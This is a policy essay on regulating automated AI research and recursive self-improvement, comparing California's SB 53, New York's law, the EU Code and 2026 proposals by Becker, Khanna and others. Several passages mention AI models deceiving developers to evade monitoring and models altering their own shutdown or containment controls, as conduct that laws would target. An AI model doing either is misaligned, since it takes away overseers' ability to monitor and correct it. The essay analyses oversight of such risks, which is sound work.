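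While amending the bill, California lawmakers folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The combined definition may be slow to change. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but it isn't required to do the same for catastrophic risk. New York's regulators can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in annual reports that begin in 2028.

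In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of these laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to go further than the laws require and negotiate limits on the pace of development that third parties could verify. The lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

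### The case for a separate entry

Much of the danger arises before a company releases anything. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of losing control of models it was still developing and disclosing this too late, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated AI research, according to Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026).

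Broadening the harms covered by SB 53 and the EU's Code to include a dangerous acceleration of AI research would effectively create a separate entry. The best argument for broadening them instead of adding an entry is that both already apply to internal use. But lawmakers would still have to drop the requirement for a single incident and describe the acceleration itself.

Automated AI research also has its own warning signs, which tests for weapons or cyberattacks don't measure. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to the prime minister, gives some recent ones. The average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six agent-workdays per working day, up from half an agent-workday at the start of the year. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads under human supervision rose from below 1% in February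 to 26%. OpenAI has officially rated a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement for the first time.

These figures measure activity or depend on each company's definitions, so they can't show how much faster progress has become. At present each company also chooses what to publish. A regulator that received the same figures from every company, calculated the same way, could at least see whether they were rising or falling.

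Another argument is that fast enough progress could make every other safeguard come too late, as AISI warns. This includes safeguards with fixed legal deadlines, such as California's and New York's requirements that companies review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If AI progress became twice as fast, a year between reviews would bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace. At OpenAI's Critical pace, it would bring five years' worth.

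OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed defense against the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is more convincing for cybersecurity than for dangers that software alone can't reduce. Pachocki also wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

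Finally, companies currently judge themselves. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that they can't be trusted to do this. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), he calls for independent, binding oversight. Pachocki wants the three companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory and wants auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

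A government could require outside audits without listing automated research as a separate risk, but the auditors would then have to apply whatever threshold each company had chosen, from a doubling at Anthropic to a fivefold pace at OpenAI. Governments would need a shared entry to hold all three companies to the same standard, though it wouldn't guarantee a good threshold.

### The case against

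Automated AI research doesn't hurt anyone directly. Hugging Face made this objection to the EU's drafters, and Scribner (2026) likewise writes in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that reaching recursive self-improvement isn't dangerous in itself. The danger comes from what the resulting systems do and whether people can control them. A law that lists both the cause and its effects might make companies assess the same harm twice.

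Lawmakers already regulate some warning signs before any harm occurs. Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Lawmakers could similarly require developers to report a sharp acceleration in AI research early, because waiting for harm would leave too little time to respond.

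The EU's drafters and OpenAI both place self-improvement under loss of control. That heading is reasonable for full recursive self-improvement, but it fits badly when research speeds up while people stay in charge.

The most serious objection is that a legal trigger would be hard to measure. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project by the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. METR had months of access to Anthropic, and its alternative estimates of the acceleration still ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. If the law set the limit at 2x, a company and its regulator could defend opposite conclusions from the same data.

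A trigger could also be easy to game. A legal ban would give companies an even stronger reason to interpret doubtful evidence in their favour than Anthropic's old pause rule did. California and New York prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. Because the evidence is so uncertain, many false statements would qualify for that exemption.

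Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the concept speculative and links it to the investment boom in AI. He points out that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind METR's estimate while preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. This is a good reason not to base a ban on company statements. But if outsiders can't check the evidence, governments have more reason to demand it, and they could do so without accepting any forecast of an intelligence explosion.

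A broad rule could also cover ordinary engineering. An agent that fixes a crashed training job speeds up AI research, and so does one that searches training data for signs of tampering. Kahn notes that some researchers also hope AI systems will find better ways to align AI. A ban on using AI to build AI could stop this work, but a duty to assess and report it wouldn't. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban than against listing automated AI research as a risk.

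### Three proposals from 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology is trying to define the risk before anyone regulates it. California state senator Josh Becker wants the state to be able to slow research down, while US congressman Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving models until the federal government approves them. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Khanna's plan from a summary he shared with CNBC.

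| Proposal | What would trigger it | Who would measure | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology's initiative | Thresholds that the institute is still working out | Not settled; the institute is working with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies | Closer monitoring and escalation, under guidance without legal force |
| Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | A finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems | Developers, in monthly reports that independent parties check | Limits on research, on automating it, or on the internal use of new models |
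| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | A model that recursively improves itself, or changes its own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | A new federal agency, with independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory | A ban until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves the activity |

The institute defines recursive self-improvement as a compounding process in which an AI system improves its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. An agent that fixes a crashed training job doesn't meet this definition, but a model that finds a better training method might, if its successor uses that method to become better at finding the next one.

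In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series for the institute, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Judging configurations makes sense because the same model is less dangerous when it suggests code to an engineer than when it can start training runs by itself. A regulator could also check a model's permissions more easily than its effect on the pace of progress.

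The difficulty is that the loop is likely to close gradually. The institute expects compounding improvements in models, tools and the systems that connect them, rather than one breakthrough. An improvement can look like routine engineering when someone approves it, and only become recognizable as part of a loop after several more improvements. Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Companies mostly use one model to help build a different one, so a rule about models that modify themselves could miss the main practice it was meant to cover.

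Becker introduced the most detailed of the three proposals on 7 December, with Bonta as a sponsor. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that developers would have to disclose how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories and that California's emergency services office would adjust the limits on computing power every quarter. The office could also require developers to use a set share of their computing power to reduce risks.

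Computing power is easier to count than progress, and the earlier formula gives a rough idea of what capping it could do. Suppose AI has doubled a company's overall pace of progress by making its algorithms improve three times as fast, and a cap then halves the computing power available for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms would improve at 2.1 times their original pace, and overall progress would still be about 1.6 times its original pace. If the cap also halved research labour, because the agents run on the same chips, overall progress would fall to about 1.25 times its original pace.

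The effect would fade if the cap were a fixed share of a growing total. A company that triples its computing power every year would make up for a halved share in less than eight months. The quarterly adjustments are therefore essential to the plan.

Companies could still influence the figures through their accounting. One project can make a model both safer and more capable, so a company might count it as risk reduction. An agent that helps staff write training code might run on the same service that customers use. Independent checks would help only if the state defined these categories precisely. Someone would also have to decide which five laboratories were moving fastest, which is partly the same measurement problem. The sixth laboratory would have no cap and could catch up.

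Khanna's ban depends even more on definitions. If "recursively self-improve" means that AI does all the work without people, the ban would cover something no company is known to have achieved, and a company might avoid the ban by having one person approve each step. If the phrase includes AI that helps people build its successor, the ban would cover much of what the leading companies already do. The part about models that alter their own shutdown controls is clearer, because auditors could look for a specific act.

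The auditors inside each laboratory may be the most useful part of Khanna's plan. They would report directly to the agency, so a company couldn't decide which evidence they passed on, the way Anthropic could with METR. Staff who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties. Both measures could work alongside a duty to report automated research, even without a ban.

Other proposals would act earlier or later. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance for Action*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls on Congress to set up a joint committee on the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Automated research could lead to superintelligence, so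 a ban on superintelligence alone could come too late for governments to prepare.

### Has any government adopted a threshold?

No official body appears to have adopted a threshold for automated AI research, although several leaders now treat it as a danger. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for humans to keep lasting control of AI. He cited an AISI finding that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can control it* (2026).

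That is a looser use of the term than AISI's own. The institute reserved the term for full automation in its primer from the same day, and wrote that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The difference matters more in a law than in a speech, because it would determine whether companies were already breaking the rules.

In September a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel welcomed it as their first recognition that companies can't manage the risks alone. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, went further and urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe.

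California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended in November that the state gain the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". That definition leaves the same loophole as a narrow reading of Khanna's ban. Newsom also wants independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

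The thresholds already in law, 10²⁵ calculations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, determine which models the rules cover but don't measure how much research those models can do. Companies must set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk under the state laws and their own tiers for loss of control under the EU's Code. Becker's bill would let a government set limits on automated research, but it has only just started moving through the legislature. A separate bill from state senator Jerry McNerney would pause the development of recursive self-improvement.
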